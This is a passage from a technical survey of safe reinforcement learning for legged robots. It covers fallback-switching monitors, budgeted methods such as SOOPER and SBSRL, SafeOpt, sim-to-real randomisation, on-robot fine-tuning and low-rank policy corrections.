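
where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold set by the designer. Otherwise the fallback policy acts, and its training favours the actions with the lowest estimated danger. The monitor tests a new proposal at every step, so a takeover can last a single step.

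Before the robot starts its task, both parts train on records that include failures. For a simulated navigation task, the researchers collected 8,000 records by steering a point into the nearest obstacle, and 455 contained a failure. On a walking robot, 455 deliberate falls at 7.5 seconds each would take almost an hour. In another task, in which an arm pulls a block from among others without toppling them, 1,000 records were enough. Performance was much worse without this training. When the software recorded the fallback's actions instead of the proposed ones, the arm rarely succeeded.

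The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Over three runs, the ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. In most of the simulated tasks, the fallback policy was in control when a violation occurred, which means the critic had detected the danger but the fallback policy failed to avoid it.

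### A hand-built trigger on a walking robot

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested fallback switching on a Unitree A1 in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022). Their learning policy adjusted the stepping frequency, the share of time each foot spends in the air, the timing of the legs and, in one task, the sideways position of the feet. A conventional controller, which plans ahead with a simplified model of the body, turned these settings into motor torques 250 times a second, so the policy did not have to set joint targets.

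The fallback policy took over when any of these limits was broken:

| Quantity | Permitted range on the A1 |
|---|---|
| Body height | 20 to 30 cm |
| Roll and pitch | Up to 0.26 radian (15 degrees) either way |
| Sideways speed | Up to 0.5 m/s |
| Roll rate | Up to 0.5 radian per second |

To choose the first version of the limits, the team used the *capture point*, the place where a moving robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In the simplest pendulum model, this point lies at a distance of

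$$x = v\sqrt{h/g}$$

from the robot's centre, where $v$ is its speed, $h$ its height and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 0.5 metres per second and a height of 25 centimetres, the distance is 8 centimetres, within the 10 that the team allowed. They then adjusted the limits on the physical robot while a random policy drove it, so building the monitor itself took some risky trials.

The software hands control back to the learning policy only if the simplified model predicts that the robot would stay within the limits over the next few steps. If the learning policy regained control as soon as the robot was back within the limits, it might break them again at once. The learning policy also loses 1 point of reward for every step under the fallback policy, which discourages it from relying on takeovers.

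The team tested different prediction lengths and limits on a simulated Laikago, a larger four-legged robot. It had to walk with its left and right feet close together, and the team counted a fall when its body dropped below 10 centimetres.

| Version | Falls | Uses of the fallback | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Prediction over 0.16 s | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
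| Prediction over 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Prediction over 0.16 s, speed and roll-rate limits halved | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking further ahead before handing back control led to fewer falls than tightening the limits did. It also reduced reward much less, because the learning policy could still explore near the limits. The 335 falls in the second row occurred over 13,600 training runs, or about one fall per 40 runs.

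On the physical A1, the team switched off the onboard prediction because it took too much computing time, and had each takeover last one second instead. For the fallback, they used a conventional controller tuned in simulation, which worked better on hardware than a learned one.

| Task | Training data | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with little energy | 45 min | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
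| Walk with feet close together | 29 min | 0 | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Balance on two legs | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps in balance, compared with two before |

The first two policies trained from scratch, while the third came from a simulator. The fallback's share of the steps dropped from 20% to almost zero in the energy task, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% in the balancing task, so the fallback policy still controlled most of the steps there at the end.

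The low number of falls is good evidence that switching can work on a legged robot, but the conventional controller made the learning problem much easier than choosing twelve joint targets. Yang and colleagues report that Recovery RL was the only other method that completed ten short runs without a fall, although all the methods used the same controller. In the first round of the narrow-walking task, the robot did not fall with either Recovery RL or the hand-built trigger, but the fallback policy acted in 6.8% of the steps with the hand-built trigger and 75.6% with Recovery RL, which is often enough to slow learning.

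The paper includes a theorem about how much an inaccurate dynamics model can lower task performance when the dynamics are linear. The theorem does not bound the number of falls, and the team acknowledge that their fallback policy sometimes fails to save the robot.

### SOOPER's spending rule

Wendl and colleagues designed SOOPER to provide such a limit, in the form of a budget on expected cost. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data, which serves as the fallback. A learned dynamics model predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. From these, the software calculates a pessimistic cost for the proposed action:

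$$Q_c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_k,a_k)\rVert\bigr)\right]$$

The sum begins with the proposed action $a$ in state $s$, and the fallback policy chooses all later actions. At each step, $c$ is the predicted cost, $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and the weight $\lambda$ converts uncertainty into extra cost. A movement with highly uncertain results therefore gets a high estimated cost even if the average prediction is harmless.

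At step $t$, the robot carries out the proposed action only if the cost so far and the pessimistic cost together stay below the budget $d$:

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 5 and the robot has already used 3. If the pessimistic cost of an action is 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the robot may proceed. If it is 2.5, the total is 5.5 and the fallback policy takes over. The monitor may later accept an action it once rejected. For example, an action with a predicted cost of 1 is rejected when uncertainty adds 1.5, but after further episodes uncertainty may add only 0.5, and the monitor then accepts the action.

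The rule checks only whether the robot could take one more step and still switch safely to the fallback policy, not whether the learning policy would be safe for the rest of the episode. The robot can therefore enter states that the fallback policy would avoid. Once the fallback policy takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends, whereas in the two earlier methods the learning policy can regain control within the episode.

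### Planning that ends at the fallback

The learning policy is trained in the dynamics model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends when the monitor would switch to the fallback policy. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the return the fallback policy would get from that state.

Suppose that estimate is 20. Training favours a route that stays within the budget if the learning policy can find one that earns 35, but favours letting the fallback policy take over if every such route earns only 15. The policy learns to respect the budget without a separate constraint or an adjustable multiplier, so any standard learning algorithm can train it. When the researchers removed the early endings in two simulated tasks, costs stayed high because the policy could not learn that it was triggering takeovers.

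Training also adds a bonus for uncertainty to the practice reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}} + \lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert$$

The bonus has two parts because the robot has to look for higher rewards and also collect data that will let it try more actions safely. The best safe gait may at first be too uncertain to try, and the data needed to show that it is safe may lie in places with low rewards. Earlier methods with guarantees usually gathered such data in a separate phase, without regard to the task.

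The same uncertainty $\sigma$ counts in an action's favour during practice and against it in the monitor, so the robot seeks out unfamiliar situations but only as far as its budget allows. In a simulated balancing task, a medium-sized bonus for uncertainty worked best. The robot explored too little with a small bonus and too much with a large one.

### Two theorems and what they assume

Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems about SOOPER. The first is that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They prove this by showing that each accepted action leaves enough of the budget to cover the cost of the fallback policy.

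This argument seems to have a gap when outcomes depend heavily on chance. Suppose the budget is 5, and an accepted action is equally likely to bring the expected total cost under the fallback policy to 2 or to 7, for an average of 4.5. If it falls to 2, the rule lets the robot take further risks that bring the total to almost 5. If it rises to 7, the fallback policy takes over and the expected total stays at 7. The average is then almost 6, which is over budget. The excess cannot be larger than the amount by which one unlucky step raises the total above its expected value, so it should be small for a robot whose expected total changes little from one step to the next.

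The second theorem shows that *regret*, the total reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The rate depends on a term that measures how complex the robot's dynamics are. If that term stayed constant, four times as many episodes would only double the total loss. Unlike many earlier results, this one covers performance during training as well as at the end.

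| Assumption | What it means for a robot |
|---|---|
| Safe prior policy | The fallback stays within the budget under every dynamics model that fits the initial knowledge |
| Calibrated uncertainty | The true dynamics lie within the model's error margins, in all states and all episodes at once |
| Known smoothness constants | The designers know how sharply the next state, the reward and the cost can change when the state or action changes slightly |
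| Bounded complexity | The designers know a limit on how complicated the dynamics are |
| Simple noise | Random disturbances follow the same bell curve at every step and do not depend on each other |

Some of these assumptions can fail without doing harm. In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its budget when the researchers added a different kind of noise to the actions, up to an eighth of their full range in either direction. It matters more that the prior policy is safe and the uncertainty is calibrated. If the fallback policy is unsafe, calling it does not help, and if the model is too confident, the monitor calls it too late.

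### The race car and the neural networks

The physical test used a small remote-controlled race car with a 60 Hz control rate, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a simulator. On average over five runs with different random seeds, training on the physical car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. The team repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 records from the car and again improved the reward while staying within the cost limit.

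The cost depended on the energy of collisions and whether the car left its area, so a light touch against a tyre added little to it. The constraint therefore limited damage without prohibiting every collision.

The software in these tests also differed from the mathematics in that it treated disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks as the model's uncertainty. Nothing ensures that the true dynamics lie within the range of the networks' predictions, so the theorem does not guarantee the race car's safety. The evidence for its safety comes from the measured costs.

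The theorem's value for $\lambda$ may also be impractically large. With a discount factor of 0.99, seven state variables, error margins of two standard deviations, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1, the formula gives a weight of about 7,200. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would then add 7.2 to the cost of a single step, more than the whole budget in the earlier example. The researchers tried several weights in simulation and found that smaller ones led to higher rewards.

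### Checking a policy against many possible robots

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check a policy before the episode begins instead of monitoring it at every step. Their method, SBSRL, draws $M$ different dynamics models that are all plausible given the data. A policy may run on the robot only if its expected cost $J_c$ is within the budget on every one of them:

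$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \qquad \text{for } m = 1,\dots,M$$

The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the real robot and the closest sampled model. With a budget of 5 and a margin of 0.5, SBSRL rejects a policy that costs 3, 4 and 4.8 on three sampled models because 4.8 exceeds the limit of 4.5, even though the average cost is only 3.9. Unlike SOOPER, SBSRL doesn't add a pessimistic penalty to every uncertain step. But it runs the policy for the whole episode, so the software can't hand over control if the episode starts badly.

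SBSRL also treats exploration as a requirement instead of a bonus. Each policy has to visit states whose total uncertainty exceeds a set threshold. If the policy with the highest reward already does so, the requirement changes nothing. Training stops when no safe policy can still meet the requirement, because there is then little left to learn.

The paper proves that, with high probability, every episode stays within the expected-cost budget and training stops after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is then close to the best one the robot could reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The guarantee doesn't cover a better gait that the robot could reach only through unsafe ones.

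The assumptions resemble SOOPER's, with the further condition that $M$ is large enough for one sample to be close to the real robot:

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-n\left(B^2/2 + \phi\right)}\right)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability that no sample is close enough, $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ limits the initial model's error, and $\phi$ grows with the accuracy required. If $B$ and $\phi$ are both 1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, a robot with seven state variables needs about 109,000 samples, and one with 30 needs about $10^{20}$. The margin is also hard to meet because it grows with the square of the episode's length.

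In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, 30 samples were enough in practice. These tests used *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give an error margin with each prediction. Their computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, so doubling the data makes them take eight times as long. The team therefore used five neural networks for the race car, and stated that the theorems do not cover this version. They first trained the networks on 25,000 records from a safe but suboptimal policy. Over 75 more episodes with each of three random seeds, the reward rose while the collision penalty stayed within its limit of 15. A version that checked only the average of the networks' estimates had higher collision penalties.

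### Tuning a few settings with SafeOpt

An older approach, *safe Bayesian optimisation*, aims for a stricter kind of safety on smaller problems. It tunes a few settings in an existing controller, such as its position and derivative gains. It tries one combination, measures performance and safety, and uses a Gaussian process to predict the results of the others.

SafeOpt, published in 2015, was the first algorithm of its type, according to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021). It aims never to try an unsafe setting at all, and it begins with at least one that the designers know to be safe. It may then try a new setting $x$ only if even a cautious prediction of its safety score is high enough:

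$$\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x) \ge h$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted score, $\sigma$ its uncertainty, $\beta$ the size of the error margin and $h$ the minimum score. Suppose the score measures how far the robot stays from tipping over and the minimum is 0. A gain with a predicted score of 3 and a margin of 2 is allowed, since the score should be at least 1. A gain with a predicted score of 4 and a margin of 5 is not, although its prediction is better. Each trial narrows the margins for similar settings, so the safe region grows outwards from the starting point.

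SafeOpt can miss a better group of settings if an unsafe region separates it from the first safe region. *GoSafe* (2021) and its successor GoSafeOpt extend the search beyond that first region. They monitor the robot while it tries an uncertain setting and switch to a known safe controller if it comes too close to failure. This is also fallback switching, but the learner adjusts a few settings between trials rather than a whole neural network.

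The guarantee covers every trial with high probability, whereas SOOPER and SBSRL limit an average. It also requires no model of how the robot moves from one state to the next. However, Wendl and colleagues point out that such methods can handle only a few parameters. A policy network with 44 inputs, two layers of 256 units and 12 outputs has about 80,000 weights, which is far too many. A legged robot could use the method to tune the gains of a controller that already walks, but not to learn joint targets from scratch.

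Later algorithms apply the same idea to places that a robot visits. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) require that a place is safe and that the robot can reach it and return from it safely. They criticise earlier methods for ignoring chance events, such as a rover skidding on loose ground. Their guarantee needs a known probability for each possible result of a movement. They demonstrated the method on a physical robot arm.

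### How far the guarantees reach on legged robots

Among the methods for training a whole policy, the one with the strongest evidence on a physical legged robot has no safety theorem:

| Method | What the mathematics covers | Tests on legged robots |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | No formal safety guarantee | A1, as a comparison method |
| Hand-built trigger (Yang and colleagues) | Loss of performance from an inaccurate linear model | A1, three tasks |
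| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Expected cost in every episode, and regret | Simulated two-legged walker and humanoid |
| SBSRL (Vignola and colleagues) | Expected cost in every episode, and the final policy | Simulated humanoid and four-legged robot |

Even SOOPER's simulated walking tests provide little evidence about falls. The constraint limited joint speed for the two-legged walker and joint position for the humanoid, so a robot could fall without violating the constraint. *SLowRL* also uses a recovery policy on a physical robot, but it starts with a policy that can already perform the task.

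Several of the theorems' assumptions are hard to satisfy for walking robots. A foot that slips off a ledge might have held if it had landed a millimetre further on, so a tiny change in the state can have a large effect. A smoothness constant big enough to cover such cases would make the monitor extremely cautious. A race car can usually brake, but a robot in mid-stride may have no action that keeps it upright, and switching to even a good fallback policy at that point would be too late to prevent a fall.

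The theorems also assume that the dynamics stay the same throughout training. A sudden change such as a frozen knee may not raise the disagreement among the ensemble's models, so the pessimistic cost stays low and the monitor may accept a dangerous stride. If the monitor rejects the stride, control passes to a fallback policy built for a robot with twelve working joints, which may not be safe with one frozen.

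## Starting in simulation and continuing on the robot

A robot can learn to walk in a simulator, where falls do no damage, and then continue training on hardware. But the simulated robot never quite matches the physical one, and a policy that depends on a detail the simulator gets wrong may make the real robot fall at its first step. Engineers therefore usually train the policy on many slightly different simulated robots.

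### Randomising the simulator

In *domain randomisation*, the software draws each simulated robot's mass, friction, motor strength and other physical parameters at random from set ranges. If $\xi$ is one set of parameters and $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ with those parameters, training looks for the policy with the best average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\bigl[J(\pi,\xi)\bigr]$$

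For the 12-kilogram Unitree A1, *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) varied the friction coefficient from 0.05, roughly as slippery as ice, to 4.5. It also varied the load from 0 to 6 kilograms and motor strength by 10% either way.

The number of simulated robots matters too. As and colleagues trained one policy for a Unitree Go1 on 128 randomised copies at once and another on 8,192. Both did about equally well in simulation, but on the physical robot the policy trained on 128 copies was less stable and earned much less reward.

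Training for the highest average reward across simulated conditions tends to make a policy cautious. Suppose a long stride earns 1 on a dry floor but leads to a fall worth −5 on ice, while a short stride earns 0.6 on both. If a tenth of the simulated floors are icy, the long stride averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so training favours the short stride. Unless the policy can distinguish the floors, the robot takes short strides on dry floors as well.

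In an extreme example from *Beyond Domain Randomization*, researchers preparing a two-legged robot for a 15-kilogram load trained one policy with loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients as low as 0.05. In simulation, the robot kept its balance by walking on its knees, which the researchers counted as a failure.

Choosing the randomisation ranges also takes engineering work. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real robot may lie outside them, and that engineers usually have to tune them by hand for each problem. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot as accurately as is practical and then randomising only what remains uncertain.

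### Why a simulation gap remains

Randomisation helps a policy tolerate the simulation gap but does not close it. Ha and colleagues list several causes of the gap in their 2024 review. Motors behave differently as they heat up, signals arrive with irregular delays, and real robots usually have soft feet, which most simulators model as rigid. A policy can also learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator and then fail on hardware.

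Wider ranges cannot remove all these errors. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding an extra torque to the joints:

$$\text{torque on the joints} = \text{commanded torque} + \Delta\tau(s,\xi)$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the extra torque that would produce the same movement in the unchanged simulator. It depends on the robot's state $s$ and the chosen parameters $\xi$. The simulator's formulas determine what form this torque can take. For example, if the motor model has no term for the uneven pull of a motor's magnets as it turns, no choice of $\xi$ can produce that effect.

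Cha and colleagues instead generate the extra torque with a small neural network that has new random weights in every episode. They aim to expose the policy to a wider variety of errors rather than to match the real ones. They report that a 100-kilogram humanoid coped better with unfamiliar conditions after this training than after ordinary randomisation.

### Fine-tuning on grass, carpet and foam

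Another response is to accept that a policy trained in simulation will sometimes fail, and let the robot continue training where it does. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, built for the Unitree A1. The robot practised side-stepping and *pacing*, in which both legs on one side swing forward together. Both movements require constant balancing.

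The policy learned them by imitation, pacing from a recording of a dog and side-stepping from an artist's animation. Half of the reward depended on how closely the joint angles $q^j$ matched those in the example, $\hat q^j$:

$$r_{\text{pose}} = \exp\Bigl(-5\sum_j (\hat q^j - q^j)^2\Bigr)$$

If each of the twelve joints is off by 0.1 radian, this part of the reward falls from 1 to 0.55. The rest of the reward depended on joint speeds, foot positions and the movement of the body. The robot estimated its own movement from an accelerometer and foot sensors, so it could train outdoors without a motion-capture system.

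The team trained each policy in simulation on flat ground, using REDQ with ten critics. When they moved to the physical robot, they emptied the replay buffer because the dynamics had changed. They then recorded 5,000 steps, or about two and a half minutes at 33 Hz, before resuming training with the same algorithm.

On the lawn, the robot had separate policies for pacing forward and backward, and the software chose between them to keep it near where it started, as in the earlier Minitaur experiments. People still had to reposition the robot occasionally.

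Another policy put the robot back on its feet after a fall. To train it, the team dropped the simulated robot from about half a metre with its body at random angles, including nearly upside down. The robot earned reward at first only for rolling the right way up and then, once upright, also for matching a standing pose. It learned a quick roll and jump that worked every time on all the test surfaces without fine-tuning. The manufacturer's routine was much slower, and less reliable on memory foam.

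| Surface | Difficulty | Before physical training | After physical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | Feet slip on grass or catch in dirt | Barely advanced when pacing forward, tended to trip when pacing backward | Paced steadily both ways with very few failures |
| Carpet | High friction deforms the rubber feet | Twitched and fell while side-stepping | Side-stepped without stumbling |
| Doormat | Feet catch in crevices | Twitched and fell while side-stepping | Side-stepped without stumbling |
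| Memory foam, 4 cm thick | Feet sink in | Twitched and fell while side-stepping | Side-stepped without stumbling |

Training took less than two hours on the lawn and less than two and a half hours on each indoor surface, including battery changes and repairs. The team tested each policy ten times before and after this training. The average return rose on every surface, especially on the lawn and the memory foam.

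These are clear improvements, but the starting policies had practised only on flat ground, so broader simulated training might have achieved some of them. The team also fine-tuned separately for each surface and did not test whether a policy adapted to foam still worked on carpet.

### Why performance drops when fine-tuning begins

A policy usually performs worse on the physical robot than in simulation because of the simulation gap. It can then get even worse when training resumes, even though it now learns from real data. As and colleagues call this a "downward spiral" and trace it to the critic, which learned its estimates in the simulator.

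Suppose the critic values the robot's usual stride at 50 and a wilder one at 48, but on the real floor they are worth only 40 and 20. The robot keeps using its usual stride, so new data soon lowers that estimate to 40. The estimate for the wilder stride may stay at 48 because the robot has not tried it. The next policy update then favours the wilder stride. If that stride takes the robot into unfamiliar states, the critic's estimates there may be even less accurate.

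When As and colleagues moved a simulated race car to slightly different dynamics and trained it with standard SAC, its performance fell and the critic overestimated the value of many actions. Real data eventually corrects such errors, but the policy may have lost its original skill by then.

### Keeping old data and slowing the policy

As and colleagues tested remedies in more than 100 physical training runs on three robots, with three random seeds per experiment. A Franka Panda arm had to pick up a cube using camera images, a Unitree Go1 had to follow speed commands, and a small race car had to park at a target. All three robots used SAC, starting with policies trained in a simulator.

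One remedy is to reuse data from earlier sessions. In each update, a share $\alpha$ of the records comes from the current session and the rest from earlier ones. This share rises from one half to one, so the old records stabilize the critic at first, and by the end training uses only new ones. The team ran four consecutive sessions on each robot, each reusing the records from those before it, and performance improved as the data accumulated. Records from the simulator also made training more stable, even though the simulator's dynamics are slightly wrong.

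If the old data is no longer available, the robot can first collect new data without changing its policy, as Smith and colleagues did on the A1. For this, As and colleagues used 5,000 steps for the Go1 and the arm and 1,250 for the car. Without this preparation, performance dropped noticeably on the Go1 and the car, but the arm still learned well.

The other remedy is to update the policy less often than the critic. As and colleagues updated it once for every 20 critic updates and also reduced its *learning rate*, which sets the size of each change. An approximate bound shows why this helps:

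$$\text{error in the policy update} \;\le\; \beta\, c\, q^{M} e$$

Here $e$ is the critic's initial error, $q$ is the fraction of it that remains after one critic update, and $M$ is the number of critic updates per policy update. The policy's learning rate is $\beta$, and $c$ measures how strongly critic errors affect the policy. If $q$ is 0.9, only 12% of the error remains after twenty critic updates. Making the policy's learning rate 30 times lower, as in the team's simulated tests, reduces the effect of the remaining error by another factor of 30.

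On all three physical robots, training did not improve performance when the software updated the policy as often as the critic and with the same learning rate, even after the robot had collected data with an unchanged policy. All three improved when the software updated the policy less often than the critic and with a lower learning rate. After about ten minutes, including physical resets and data transfer, the arm picked up the cube almost every time. The physical tests changed the frequency and the learning rate together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

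Training happened between episodes, so the policy never changed while the robot was moving. On the Go1, an episode of 1,000 steps led to 1,250 critic updates but only about 62 policy updates. People still reset the robots and monitored their safety.

The Go1 results do not show that such a robot needs physical training to walk. The researchers limited its simulated training to forward speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second, instead of the usual 1.5, to leave room for improvement. A policy trained without this limit worked well on the physical robot from the start. The arm results are better evidence that physical training is useful, because camera images and the contact between a gripper and an object are harder to simulate.

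### Broad simulation and adaptation from memory

Researchers disagree about whether legged robots need to train on hardware. Walking controllers are usually trained in simulation, and Frey and colleagues say simulation-only training is also widely used for getting up after a fall. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a Go1 policy only in simulation. The physical robot reached 2.0 metres per second, followed speed commands about as well as it did with the manufacturer's controller, and recovered better from large disturbances. When trained from scratch on hardware, the same model of robot reached 0.62 metres per second with APRL and 0.98 with the partly learned dynamics model of Levy and colleagues.

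A policy can also adapt to new conditions without changing its weights. Kumar and colleagues designed RMA (Rapid Motor Adaptation) to do this within a second. In simulation, one network compresses 17 numbers describing the friction, load and other conditions into eight numbers, called $z$. The policy receives $z$ as an extra input, so it can learn different gaits for dry floors and ice.

The physical robot cannot measure these conditions directly, so another network learns to estimate $z$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. If a leg moves less than expected, for example, the robot may be carrying a load. This network has to train on data collected while the policy walks using the network's own poor early estimates, so the data includes stumbles as well as good walking. On the robot, the network updates its estimate of $z$ at 10 Hz, while the policy runs at 100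 Hz.

With RMA, a physical A1 crossed sand, mud, tall grass and hiking trails without failing. It succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. Kumar and colleagues argue that collecting even three to five minutes of data on rocky ground might be impractical, because a robot that walks badly there could damage itself.

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extends the memory to as much as 18 seconds. Its policy is a transformer, a type of network suited to long sequences, trained in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. During training, the policy makes several attempts with the same robot and keeps the earlier ones in memory, so it can learn to use information from a fall in the next attempt.

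In simulation, the team tested the policy on ten robots that were not in its training data. The score was the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy averaged 0.96 immediately and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each particular robot.

The team also locked one knee of a physical Unitree Go2. The robot tipped forward at first but was walking on its other three legs after two or three seconds, although the training had included no three-legged robots. With APRL, a robot with a frozen joint needed two and a half minutes of further training to catch up with the fixed-limit policy. LocoFormer's physical tests are demonstrations without success rates, so they do not show how reliably it adapts. Training LocoFormer took 500 times as much computation as training a policy for a single robot.

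### Correcting the simulator

Some researchers use data from a real robot to improve the simulator and then train the policy there. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) hang a robot in the air and record its legs swinging at increasing speeds for 20 to 60 seconds. They then adjust the simulator until the simulated legs move the same way. They fit four parameters for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and any constant error in its angle) and one delay for the whole robot, so a robot with 12 joints has 49 parameters.

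With these parameters fixed, the team trained policies without randomising the joint dynamics, but still varied the terrain and ground friction. The policies worked on three main robots and ten others. The robot hangs with its feet off the ground during the recording, so it cannot fall, but the data contains no information about the ground.

Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, use data from walking instead. Even a small difference soon puts a simulated robot and a real one in different poses, so comparing them moment by moment is misleading. Dao and Fern compare the overall spread of joint angles, joint speeds and actions. For each measurement, they sort the real and simulated values separately and add up the differences between the two lists:

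$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\bigr|$$

If a real knee is always 0.1 radian more bent than the simulated one, every difference is 0.1 radian, even if the two recordings start at different points in the stride. The software trains a small network to add torque to each simulated joint, continuing until the differences are small. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator.

One physical test used a Go2 with a spring tied to its right rear leg. In four-second trials with the original policy, the robot drifted by more than 2 metres in some directions and failed to walk sideways in one direction. After the correction, which used 64 four-second recordings, it walked in every direction and drifted by less than half a metre.

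The method needs a policy that already works to some degree. When Dao and Fern tried the method on the humanoid Digit, the robot fell whenever it tried to walk backward, so they had no recordings of backward walking. The corrected simulator could not reproduce the problem, and the new policy failed in the same way.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, an essay on robot learning in general, Vedder predicts with "a high degree of confidence" that building simulators from real data and training in them will win out. Results for walking robots so far suggest that success depends on what has changed.

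### The case for learning on the machine

Dao and Fern argue that a policy with fixed weights can adapt only within the range of conditions covered in training. Smith and colleagues found the same limit in simulation. They trained their own version of RMA on flat ground, and it did well there, but its performance dropped sharply on rugged or very slippery terrain. Fine-tuning also began badly on that terrain but eventually succeeded. Kumar and colleagues trained the original RMA on uneven terrain and with much lower friction, so this comparison does not show RMA at its best. LocoFormer's three-legged walking suggests that broad training can prepare a policy for some changes its designers did not simulate.

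*Beyond Domain Randomization* compares several approaches on the same simulated two-legged robot. The table shows how often the robot followed a ten-second command without failing. "Fitted simulator" means the researchers estimated the load and friction from recorded movements and retrained the policy with those values.

| Method | 15-kilogram load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
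| Wide randomisation | 0% (walked on its knees) | 0% (similar crouch) |
| RMA with wide randomisation | 70% | 95% |
| Fitted simulator | 96% | 0% |
| Learned dynamics model | 97% | 99% |

The fitted simulator worked well under the load but failed on the slippery floor, because it estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. With RMA, the robot usually stayed upright, but under the load it used about 50% more power than with the learned model. The learned model did best in both conditions.

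On the physical robot, the starting policy failed all five trials in each condition. After training in the learned model, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and all five on an oily floor. The physical tests did not include RMA or the fitted simulator. The data for the learned model came from 20 different policies, because a model trained on data from only one policy can wrongly predict that a dangerous gait is stable. Collecting this data may have been risky, and the researchers leave safer collection to future work.

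The thesis *Enabling Robot Autonomy Through Real-World Practice* argues more broadly for physical training, on the grounds that robots remain confined to tasks where people can anticipate everything the robot will meet, and that learning on the job would remove this restriction. Wear is hard to anticipate because each robot wears differently. But there is little direct evidence, mostly reports like that of Ibarz and colleagues, whose walking policies sometimes stopped working after a few weeks.

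The review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) concludes that combining accurate simulators, targeted randomisation and adaptation on the robot is more reliable than using any one of them alone. *SLowRL* and *SHOES* (2026) both start in simulation and then adapt legged robots on hardware.

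## Adapting through small corrections to a frozen policy

When a robot fine-tunes its whole policy, every weight can change, including those that keep it upright. Some researchers instead freeze the weights from simulated training and train only a small correction to them. The robot starts with exactly the behaviour it learned in simulation, and if practice goes badly, an engineer can restore the original policy by removing the correction.

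Restricting what learning can change also restricts exploration. A robot explores partly through random noise in its actions and partly by trying the slightly different policy that each update produces. Freezing most of the policy leaves the noise but rules out many of the policies the robot might otherwise have tried. If the correction can only lengthen or shorten the existing stride, for example, the robot never tries to hop on its front legs, but it also never finds a better gait that differs greatly from the old one.

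A correction can still be too large, so some methods limit its size as well. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much two probability distributions differ. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) proves that if the divergence between the corrected and original policies is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, and both have the same noise, the correction $\mu_r$ to the average action satisfies

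$$\lVert \mu_r(s) \rVert \le \sqrt{2\,\epsilon\,\lambda_{\max}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the noise in any direction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 radian, the variance is 0.01. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, no joint's average target can then move by more than 0.02 radian.

*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) hypothesizes that the permitted size and direction of a correction matter more than its permitted complexity. An unlimited correction can work against the movements that keep the robot balanced.

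### Low-rank updates

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which Hu and others introduced in 2021 for language models, restricts how each layer of a network can change. A layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by a table of weights $W_0$. LoRA leaves this table alone and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

For a layer with $k$ inputs and $d$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix and $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix. The *rank* $r$ is usually small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor.

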